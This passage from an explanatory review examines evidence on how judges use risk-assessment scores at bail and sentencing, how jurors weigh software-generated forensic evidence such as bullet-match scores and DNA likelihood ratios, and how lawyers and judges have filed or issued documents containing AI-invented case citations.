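These judges were influenced by the tool but often overrode it. To test whether the overrides improved decisions, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 with the lowest scores would have led to only 14 such failures, her departures from the ranking made things worse. Judges had jailed some of the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned judges more or less by chance, and the most lenient judges had released nearly everyone with a low score.

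By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. Their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to override at random. The 10% who did better than the tool had similar politics and experience to their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

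The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts outside the score that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants. Override rates therefore don't reliably measure how often judges examine the score, because a judge who departs from it may only have swapped one shortcut for another.

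The judge beat the tool in Dane County, while the tool beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, and much of this difference comes from how the studies treated harshness. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment with its own threshold for cash bail, which was stricter than the judge's, so it inevitably set more bail that turned out to be unnecessary. Angelova and colleagues had the tool release defendants at the same rate as each judge and compared only how well the tool and the judge ranked them. A tool can rank people fairly well even if its threshold is wrong. The two places also used different tools, and the mid-Atlantic one had been built and updated on local defendants.

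Other research suggests that ignoring a good ranking can lead to worse decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were lenient with high-risk people accused of something minor. But most courts use nothing as accurate as this model. One review looked at studies of six pretrial tools. When comparing a randomly chosen person who failed on pretrial release with one who didn't, the tools had a 64% to 73% chance of ranking the person who failed as the higher risk, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A thoughtful judge should expect to disagree with such a tool fairly often.

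### How influence changes over the years

Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often overrode the tool's recommendations and that its influence fell over time. Their simulation suggests that if judges had followed every recommendation to divert, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but there would have been slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score, which is doubtful if judges had good reasons to worry about the people they imprisoned.

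Overriding a risk score also means something different at sentencing than at bail. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were legally allowed to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so overriding an accurate forecast was a mistake by that legal standard. A sentencing judge may also punish for the gravity of the crime or to deter others, so she can accept that a burglar is unlikely to reoffend and still think he deserves prison.

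*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes a 2018 evaluation by Stevenson that found a similar pattern at the bail stage in Kentucky. Judges' use of risk assessments there rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when the administration's early support for the tool faded. This fits the suggestion from Albright's Kentucky results that judges follow a recommendation partly to protect themselves from blame, since a recommendation offers little protection if nobody in charge still cares about it.

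The declines in Virginia and Kentucky don't prove that the influence of risk scores always fades, because courts could restore what they withdrew. A chief judge who began asking colleagues to explain each override might well raise agreement with the scores again within weeks, without changing how much anyone trusted them.

### What judges say they do with scores

Judges' accounts suggest more agreement with risk scores than the field data do. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019) in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If both answers are accurate, at least 16% of the judges usually decide in line with a tool they don't usually agree with, though the two questions differed slightly. Some of these judges may be following court policy.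 In later interviews, judges called the scores valuable but doubted their accuracy, and said they used them case by case.

Esthappan found that judges used risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased the competing pressures on them. The judges had large caseloads and little time, a legal duty to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and voters and newspapers watching for mistakes. Between July 2022 and July 2023, he interviewed 27 of the 61 judges handling pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, along with 46 pretrial officers, public defenders and prosecutors. He also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

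Suppose a judge wants to keep a man in jail because the police report alarms her. If his score is 5, she cites it on the record as her reason, and if it is 2, she cites the police report instead. A researcher who studied only her transcripts would think she deferred to high scores, even though the score changed neither decision. Such selective citation would make the *Loomis* rule very hard to enforce, because an appeal court sees the reasons a judge gives but cannot observe the sentence she would have passed without the score.

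Fewer than half of the judges in Esthappan's four courts took part in the interviews, and people can't reliably report what influenced them. A judge may believe that a score only confirmed her view when it had shaped that view from the start. The interviews can reveal a practice that court data would miss, but they can't establish how many decisions it affects.

Elsewhere, judges have paid the tools little attention. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing instrument and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. The state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool after years of public opposition, counties differed in how they ordered pre-sentence reports, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. These factors mattered more than distrust of algorithms. Esthappan also cites research by the sociologist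 Angèle Christin in a southern county, where judges saw risk scores as a way of supervising them and effectively disregarded the scores.

These accounts differ too much to support a single explanation of how judges respond to risk scores. A score is much more likely to influence a judge when it appears on the front page of every file with a recommendation, and a supervisor checks for compliance, than when she has to look for it.

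### Lay people in the laboratory

Laboratory studies can record what a person thinks before seeing the advice, which courts almost never do. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

That percentage is easy to misread because a person who already agrees with the advice has nothing to change. If participants had at first disagreed with the algorithm in 28% of cases, changing their answer in 7% of cases would mean that they gave way in a quarter of their disagreements. The resemblance to the 5.6-point effect in Dane County is largely a coincidence, since one figure measures individual changes of mind and the other measures a net difference between two groups of hearings.

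In Green and Chen (2019), people who saw a risk assessment made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. They rejected too much of the algorithm's good advice, or failed to tell it from the bad.

Most participants in such experiments are members of the public who work online for small payments. They read a summary of the same few facts that the algorithm uses, and nobody will blame them if a defendant misses court. A judge also has a police report and sometimes a lawyer's argument, which should make her rely on the score less because she knows things that it leaves out. But she may also fear being blamed and harming her career, which should make her rely on it more. The experiments show that people don't automatically adopt a risk score, but they can't replace evidence from courts.

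### Race and the choice to override

Judges' overrides can lead to unequal treatment even when the score doesn't. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that race predicted departures from the tool's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Age, marital status and employment also predicted departures, but toward more lenient sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the racial pattern may reflect bias among judges. It could also partly reflect facts that judges knew but the data didn't include, though that explanation would need to identify those facts.

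Bail decisions show hints of the same pattern. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants who stayed in jail despite a recommendation to release them were more likely to be non-white than those released as recommended. They also had longer records, so race may not explain the difference. Angelova and colleagues' survey of the judges offers stronger evidence. Judges whose overrides did worse than the tool attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting bail. Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research group, found that New York City judges neither followed assessment recommendations nor treated defendants consistently across races.

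An unremarkable average override rate can hide racial differences in how judges treat a tool's recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and judges release 70 of the Black defendants and 90 of the white defendants. The judges followed the tool in 80% of cases overall, but Black defendants were three times as likely to be detained despite a recommendation for release.

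Such a gap doesn't prove that the tool made matters worse. If judges had released 60 and 90 people from the same two groups before the court adopted it, the tool would have narrowed the gap from 30 points to 20, even though the remaining overrides fell mainly on Black defendants. Settling this requires a comparison with decisions made without the tool. Researchers had such a comparison in Dane County, where showing judges the assessment made no significant difference to racial disparities. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 studies and also found little evidence that risk assessment increases disparities, but they noted a shortage of good research.

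In Dane County, the risk-score printout may have affected decisions about women and men differently. Counts published by Imai and colleagues show that women were released without a deposit in 79% of hearings without the printout and 84% with it. For men, the rate fell from 74% to 72%. The researchers call this pattern suggestive, but the data include only 400 women, so it could be due to chance.

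### Is there evidence of over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance", and that risk assessment has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They base this on the Dane County trial, the high override rates in several places and the decline in Virginia. They are right on the narrow point that judges do not adopt scores wholesale, because the judges in these studies rejected many recommendations, even in a setting as hurried as any court is likely to be.

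Some of their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusions. They say judges in Dane County followed the assessment 70% of the time when they saw it, but that is roughly the rate for hearings in which the judge didn't see it. The correct figure, 75.5%, is more useful because it can be compared with the 70%, and the gap is small. They also treat the unchanged error rates as a sign that the tool had little impact. Error rates would stay the same if a judge ignored the tool, but also if she followed one that was exactly as accurate as she was.

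Whether the effect is "modest" also depends on which cases and studies one looks at. The 14-point drop at the cut-off in the mid-Atlantic city was not modest for the people just above it, and Albright's estimate for marginal cases in Kentucky was larger still. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), that found what they call small reductions in incarceration. The pooled odds ratio was 0.63, so a court that locked up 30% of defendants would instead lock up about 21%. That is not a trivial reduction, but the true effect may be much smaller, because Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies as seriously at risk of bias.

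The evidence is also narrow, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge. It comes from a few instruments, nearly all in the United States, and most are short checklists built from facts the judge already has. A judge can look at a score of 5, see that it comes mostly from two missed court dates in the defendant's teens, and decide that they don't matter. She would find it harder to dispute a score from a system that drew on thousands of records and gave no reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that more advanced machine learning might produce different results. Their searches were also not exhaustive, so the review may have missed studies with contrary findings.

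An override rate counts departures from good and bad advice alike, so a judge could override 20% of recommendations on a hunch and accept the other 80% without reading them. None of these studies measured how often judges notice an error in a score's inputs. Researchers could hardly plant false convictions in real files, but they could study the clerical errors that some courts later correct. If the original scores survive, researchers could check whether judges relied on the wrong score when they set bail.

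## How much weight do jurors give to evidence produced by software?

Unlike a bail judge, a juror usually sees software output only once. Public defenders have told researchers that jurors accept software output uncritically, but experiments support this only in part. Mock jurors tend to trust forensic experts a great deal, but in the most direct test, an algorithm added little to that trust. Most people also give a large likelihood ratio far less weight than its size would justify.

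### A bullet-matching algorithm in a mock trial

Firearms examiners compare the scratches on two bullets under a microscope and judge by eye whether the same gun fired both. Statisticians have developed an algorithm that makes a similar comparison from 3D scans and gives a match score between 0 and 1. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, tested how jurors might react to the algorithm. They asked 569 American adults to read testimony from a fictional trial for attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun found in a car that police had stopped.

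Each person read a randomly assigned version. The examiner reported a match, no match or an inconclusive result. In some versions the examiner also gave the algorithm's score (0.989 for the match), and a second expert explained how the algorithm worked and what its limits were.

When the bullets matched, 62% of participants voted to convict, compared with 7% when the result was inconclusive and 5% when the bullets didn't match. Adding the algorithm made little difference to participants' estimates of how likely the defendant was to be guilty. They also didn't seem to mistake the match score for a probability of guilt, which the researchers had worried about.

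The reliability ratings are less informative. Across all versions, 89% of participants put the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories. If people already think the examiner is extremely reliable, an algorithm can't raise their rating much. The votes and the estimates of guilt had more room to change, so they are better evidence that the algorithm added little.

But the algorithm always agreed with the examiner, so a participant who already believed the examiner had no reason to change her mind. The experiment doesn't show what jurors would do if the two disagreed, or if a police officer read out the score and no examiner testified.

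One result does look like deference. Of the 259 people who read about the algorithm, 100 rated their understanding of it at 3 or lower on a five-point scale, but only nine rated its expert as less than moderately credible. So at least 91 people found the expert at least moderately credible without feeling they understood the method well. That may be sensible, since most people trust engineers in the same way, but it means their trust depended more on the witness than on the explanation.

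### How people misread a likelihood ratio

DNA software presents jurors with a harder problem, because its likelihood ratio is only part of the calculation they need. The full calculation is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a defendant and 10,000 other men could have left the DNA at a crime scene, and no other evidence points to any of them. The odds that the defendant left it are 1 to 10,000. The software reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises the odds to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. In a simple case, this ratio means that about one unrelated man in 1,000 would fit the DNA as well as the man who left it. About ten of the other 10,000 men would fit too, so the defendant is one of about eleven men who fit.

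A juror who hears that the evidence is "a thousand times more probable" if the DNA is the defendant's may think the odds are a thousand to one that it is his, a probability of 99.9%. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. It does the most harm when the prosecution has little evidence besides the software result. It does no harm if the other evidence has already made the odds even, because the correct odds are then also a thousand to one.

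Most people seem to give an expert's likelihood ratio too little weight. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers on how people without training understand these ratios. Researchers can calculate the ratio a person effectively used by dividing her odds after hearing the expert's ratio by her odds before. On average, people used a much smaller ratio than the expert gave them. They often treated a ratio of 1 million as if it were below 10.

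In the example above, a juror who treated the ratio of 1,000 as if it were 10 would put the probability that the DNA was the defendant's at about 0.1%, while one who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would put it at 99.9%. A jury could easily include both, so even if jurors give the evidence too little weight on average, a few may still be far too certain.

The measured rate of the fallacy depends heavily on how researchers test for it. When they inferred it from people's own estimates, between 8% and 17% of those who heard a likelihood ratio seemed to commit it. When they showed people a written statement of the fallacy and asked whether it was correct, as many as 93% failed to reject it. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many of these people agreed with the statement because its wording resembled the testimony, which seems likely.

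Jurors may also have trouble telling strong results from weak ones. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people sort ratios into low and high, with the dividing line somewhere between 100 and 450, and ignore differences within each group. Jurors may not make even that distinction. Rogers and Vanderplas describe an experiment by Garrett and colleagues (2018) that used ratios from a fingerprint program called FRStat. Jurors' estimates of how likely it was that the print was the defendant's did not differ significantly across ratios from 10 to 100,000. Even if jurors undervalue large ratios, this could hurt a defendant facing a ratio of 10, because jurors may give it as much weight as a much larger one.

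Some of the discounting is reasonable, because a likelihood ratio usually assumes that nobody in the laboratory switched two samples. If the chance of a mistake that would falsely implicate the defendant is 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 1 million should count for only about 1,000. To justify treating it as 10, a juror would have to think that such mistakes happen about one time in ten.

Explaining what a likelihood ratio means doesn't seem to help much. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of an expert giving a ratio of 30 or 3,000, with or without an explanation of what it meant. According to Morrison and colleagues' review, 7 of the 232 people who heard the explanation used the ratio correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't. These counts exclude cases where a correct answer and the fallacy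 would look the same.

### When the software gives an opinion on the case

Some experiments have given people an AI system's assessment of the whole case, which is closer to advice than to evidence. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) showed 150 people in Spain witness statements from three criminal cases and asked them to rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Participants also received an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system, and in the third case this assessment contradicted the statements.

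Only 17% of participants accepted the wrong assessment, but it still made answers less accurate. Of the 74 people who judged the third case before seeing the assessment, 49 gave the right answer at first and only 32 did so afterwards. Of the other 42, ten ended up adopting the system's view and 32 settled on "medium". So the wrong advice mostly left people unsure. An unsure juror in a criminal trial should acquit, so such an error is less dangerous to an innocent defendant than to the prosecution.

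Among the 76 people who saw the wrong assessment before giving their own judgement, only 37% judged correctly. In the other two cases, the assessment was correct, and seeing it first improved accuracy instead. Of those who saw it first, 63% got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first.

In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) tested whether people defer more to a human judge than to an AI system. They ran two experiments in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help to decide sentences. Participants read about a murder case in which a judge and an AI system disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. Switching the recommendations made no significant difference to the participants' sentences. The facts of the case mattered far more. In the first experiment,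 on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison), participants averaged 5.2 for a woman who killed her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him, and 3.4 for one whose husband had regularly beaten her.

Everyone received both recommendations, so this could mean either that people trusted the judge and the AI system equally or that they ignored both. Xie (2026) reanalysed the data in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* and found that any difference between the judge's influence and the AI system's was very small in the first experiment, while the second experiment was inconclusive.

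### Facial recognition reaches jurors through other people

Jurors may never hear what a facial recognition program produced, as in *Arteaga*, and may have to rely on people the program may already have influenced. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, studied that influence in 149 members of the public who played the part of facial examiners rather than jurors.

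Each participant compared a surveillance photograph with three faces that a program had supposedly found. In one task the faces came with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. Participants rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the photograph than the face with the lowest, by 4.2 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale. But when asked which man had committed the crime, they chose the three faces almost equally often. The 74% who chose anyone were wrong, since all three men were presumably innocent.

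A random detail about a man's past had more effect on that choice. In a second task, 51% of the people who picked someone chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, about twice the share for either of the others. The two tasks aren't fully comparable, because the first used white faces and the second used Black faces. Participants also did very badly on an attention check, which may have hidden some effects.

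Software can sway professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment by Dror and colleagues (2012), who shuffled the list of possible matches from a fingerprint database before giving it to working examiners. The examiners were more likely to declare a match with whichever print was at the top, whether or not it was the right one.

When an officer testifies that she compared the faces herself and saw a match, jurors may think that she and the program reached the same answer independently. If the program's score influenced her, her opinion adds less than they suppose, because they are in effect counting the software's result twice.

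There is very little evidence on whether jurors trust a facial recognition match more than an eyewitness or a DNA program. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (Sanford, 2025) outlines a student experiment comparing facial recognition with an eyewitness and with physical evidence, but reports no results.

### What makes jurors more sceptical?

An opposing expert can change how jurors see forensic evidence. In *Battling to a Draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) ran a mock trial with 1,716 jury-eligible adults, in which the prosecution's expert linked the defendant to a fingerprint. Some participants then heard a defence expert explain the general risk of error, others heard one say that the print was too poor to use, and others heard one say that it wasn't the defendant's. All three kinds of testimony significantly changed how participants saw the prosecution's evidence, but the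 general warning was less effective than new evidence about the print.

Defendants without access to a system's records may be able to offer only a general warning that software can be wrong, as happened in Seema Misra's trial. An expert who could rerun a DNA sample through another program, or point to a specific fault, would probably be more persuasive.

A defence lawyer who can't afford an expert has to rely on cross-examination, which may do little to reduce the weight jurors give to the evidence. In an experiment described in *Certainty and uncertainty in reporting fingerprint evidence*, questions designed to expose weaknesses in a fingerprint comparison had no effect on the weight people gave it.

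Judges can also tell jurors about error rates. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020) reports an experiment in which 897 people read an account of a robbery trial with either fingerprint evidence or evidence from a newer technique for comparing voices. The expert either declared a definite match or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions either mentioned error rates or didn't. According to a summary by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, mentioning error rates in fingerprint cases reduced guilty votes when the expert declared a definite match, but not when the expert gave a likelihood ratio.

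An instruction that reduces guilty votes doesn't necessarily improve verdicts, because it could simply make jurors equally suspicious of good and bad evidence. To find out whether an instruction helps jurors tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the quality of the evidence as well as the instruction.

The same experiment is evidence against the idea that new technology dazzles jurors. Garrett and colleagues estimated that the odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence as with voice comparison. If half the people who read about a fingerprint voted guilty, about one in eight of those who read about a voice comparison would do so.

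Jurors may give more weight to a forensic scientist's experience than to scientific validation of the method. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, describes an experiment by a researcher named Schweitzer in which experience seemed to influence jurors more, although it didn't appear to change their verdicts. This is awkward for courts that admit a program and leave doubts about its validation to the jury, as the appeals court did in *Gissantaner*.

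### The missing jury room

Like the laboratory studies of bail, these experiments had no real stakes. Most replaced the trial with a short transcript, and no participants watched a witness struggle under live cross-examination. Half of Rogers and Vanderplas's participants finished within about 18 minutes. More realistic conditions can change the results. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* describes research in which one effect appeared in online experiments but not in a realistic jury simulation.

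The most serious gap in these experiments is probably that participants didn't deliberate. If each of twelve jurors had an independent 62% chance of favouring conviction, as participants did after the bullet match, more than 99% of juries would begin their discussion divided. A juror who understood the software might correct the others, or a confident juror who had misread the likelihood ratio might persuade them. Experiments that record only individual votes can't show which happens more often.

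## Do lawyers and judges check what their own AI tools tell them?

Unlike jurors, who can't test the software behind the evidence they hear, lawyers can look up a chatbot's case citation in about a minute, but many don't. Courts around the world have dealt with AI-invented material in more than 2,000 cases, and in 2025 two American judges had to withdraw rulings that their staff had prepared with AI.

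### How a chatbot invents a case

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. It learns what is likely from an enormous amount of text, including court decisions. Case citations are very regular. An American one has two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, and a court and year in brackets. If a lawyer asks for a case that supports her argument, the model can write a citation in this form because every part is plausible, even if no court ever decided such a case. It can then write a convincing summary of the invented decision. People call these inventions hallucinations.

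AI products made for lawyers search a database of real cases and give the results to the model before it answers, which is meant to prevent hallucinations. The model can still misread a case or make up a quotation from it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may well do better.

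A lawyer can check a citation by typing it into a legal database, whereas a defendant who wants to test a DNA program may need an expert, the source code and a court order. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the Free Law Project, an American non-profit organisation, builds free tools that check citations against court records. Because checking is easy and free, an invented case in a brief is much better evidence of deference than an unchallenged DNA result, although the lawyer may have been rushed or assumed a colleague had checked, rather than trusted the chatbot.

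The quick check won't show whether a brief misstates what the court decided in a real case. Someone has to read the decision to find that out, which can take an hour.

### From *Mata* to *Ayinde*

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline in New York. His lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance", which is more serious than naively trusting ChatGPT.

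Castel attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then added its full text, according to UNC Law Library. They removed it within a few days, but until then a lawyer who searched for *Varghese* there could have found it. Both companies now put warnings on decisions that discuss fake cases. Only one other court has since cited *Varghese*, and it did so to illustrate the danger.

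In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court considered two sets of false citations together. A barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other matter, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had in turn relied on AI tools. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that citing fake cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

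The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of suspected and confirmed British cases of fake citations, which reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). In November the *Guardian* reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to an extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). If so, lawyers who never chose to use a chatbot can still end up citing cases that AI made up.

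### What the count can and can't measure

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept the main international database of AI hallucinations in legal filings since April 2025. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

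These figures don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people have prepared with AI. The 60% share for self-represented people doesn't prove that they check less carefully than lawyers, since they may use chatbots more, or their opponents may check their documents more closely.

Charlotin's database also omits undetected errors. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material and discussed it more than in passing. If an opponent spots a fake and the lawyer quietly withdraws it, there may be no decision to include. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs with fake citations in each of two years. Opponents catch 100 in the first year and, with better checking software, 300 in the second. If each catch led to a decision, the database would show a threefold rise even though lawyers had become no more careless.

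The recent fall is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The last figure covers little more than half a quarter, and new decisions take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and considers the total fairly small. His explanation is plausible, but judges could also be writing fewer decisions about a problem that has become familiar.

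Scientific publishing has better data. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about the papers, and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Researchers could do the same for courts by drawing a random sample of briefs and looking up every citation. In the United States they would have no official national figures to build on, because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which administers the federal courts, told the Senate that it did not systematically track such incidents nationally.

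Even that sample wouldn't show how often lawyers check. The filed briefs would contain ten fakes if chatbots put 500 into the drafts and lawyers removed 490, but also if chatbots put in only ten and nobody checked.

### Two rulings with invented material

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, paused a state ban on diversity programmes in public schools. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't in the case, as Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025) reports. The same month Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that had allowed investors to continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion included quotations that didn't exist.

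Both judges responded to an inquiry from Senator Chuck Grassley. In his letter, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the public case file, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". According to FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*, Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and that his draft had also gone out before the routine reviews.

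Premature publication explains how the mistakes became public, but not why the clerk and the intern left them in the drafts or whether the skipped reviews would have caught them. Wingate's usual process included citation-checking software, which might not have detected that the order named the wrong parties.

Lawyers for the parties found the errors in both cases. CorMedix's lawyer wrote to Neals about misattributed quotations and misreported decisions, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals issued a corrected opinion in August and reached the same result. A losing party without a lawyer would have been much less likely to notice such errors, and judges decide many cases in which one side has none.

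Each judge then changed his procedures. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printouts are a good safeguard against invented cases, because someone has to find a case to print it, but they don't guard against careless reading. Neals had already banned generative AI in research and drafting, but only verbally, so he put the ban in writing.

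### How many judges use AI?

In the best survey so far, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 American federal judges in their population in late 2025, and 112 answered. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). Legal research was the most common purpose, reported by 30% of judges according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026).

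The survey went to a random sample of judges, but those who replied were self-selected. If none of the 390 who didn't reply had ever used AI, about 14% of the sample would be users, and if all of them had, about 91% would be. Neither extreme is likely. Judges who like AI might have been keener to reply, while those worried about criticism might have kept quiet. The share of users also doesn't measure deference, since a judge can use AI for research and still read every case it suggests.

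Policies on AI vary between judges' chambers. About a third of the judges who replied permit or encourage it, 20% formally prohibit it and nearly 18% discourage it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. On 31 July 2025 the federal judiciary circulated interim guidance that allows the use of AI but advises against delegating core judicial functions to it and recommends that users independently verify everything it produces. In September 2026 the judge who leads the judiciary's AI task force said it had prepared 30 recommendations and might have further guidance within a year, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a Reuters report.

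The guidance for English judges is stricter about research. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* explains that it suggests AI may help with summaries and administrative work but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* added that AI should support judges' decisions but not replace them.

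An AI summary can be harder to check than AI research, although it may seem safer. A judge can quickly look up a case that a tool suggests, but she has to read all 400 pages of a document to find out what a summary of it left out.

### Would a lawyer notice the mistake?

Few experiments have given lawyers or judges faulty AI advice and counted how many errors they caught, so there is no reliable estimate of how often either profession catches such errors. Experiments on radiologists and mock jurors are an imperfect substitute, because lawyers, unlike those participants, can look up the answer.

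AI tools' mistakes can be convincing. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often each one gave a wrong verdict while rating its own confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI frequently applied rules that later amendments had replaced. Looking up the citation wouldn't necessarily expose this kind of error, because an outdated case still exists.

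A useful experiment would give practising lawyers a draft brief with three planted faults, such as an invented case, a false quotation and a repealed rule. Researchers would tell half the lawyers that an AI tool wrote the draft and the other half that a junior colleague did. If lawyers missed more faults when they thought AI wrote the draft, that would point to automation bias. If both groups missed equally many, the problem would be careless supervision, which predates AI tools.

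### What sanctions have changed

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison hoped that the publicity around *Mata* would keep lawyers from making the same mistake. He called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). The rise in American entries involving lawyers supports his later view, although AI use grew at the same time and there might have been even more entries without the penalties.

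Most penalties are too small to give a busy lawyer much financial reason to check. By Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers had a penalty or fee award above one dollar, with a median of $3,000. The largest was about $110,000. If one in 20 unchecked briefs contains a fake, courts catch half of those, and the lawyer pays $3,000 each time, the expected cost is $75 per unchecked brief. That is less than many lawyers charge for the hour it might take to check one.

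Lawyers who don't check what their AI tools tell them can face serious professional consequences. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), another appeals court removed a lawyer from a case without pay. That lawyer had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. People who represent themselves often get only a warning, but several have lost their claims.

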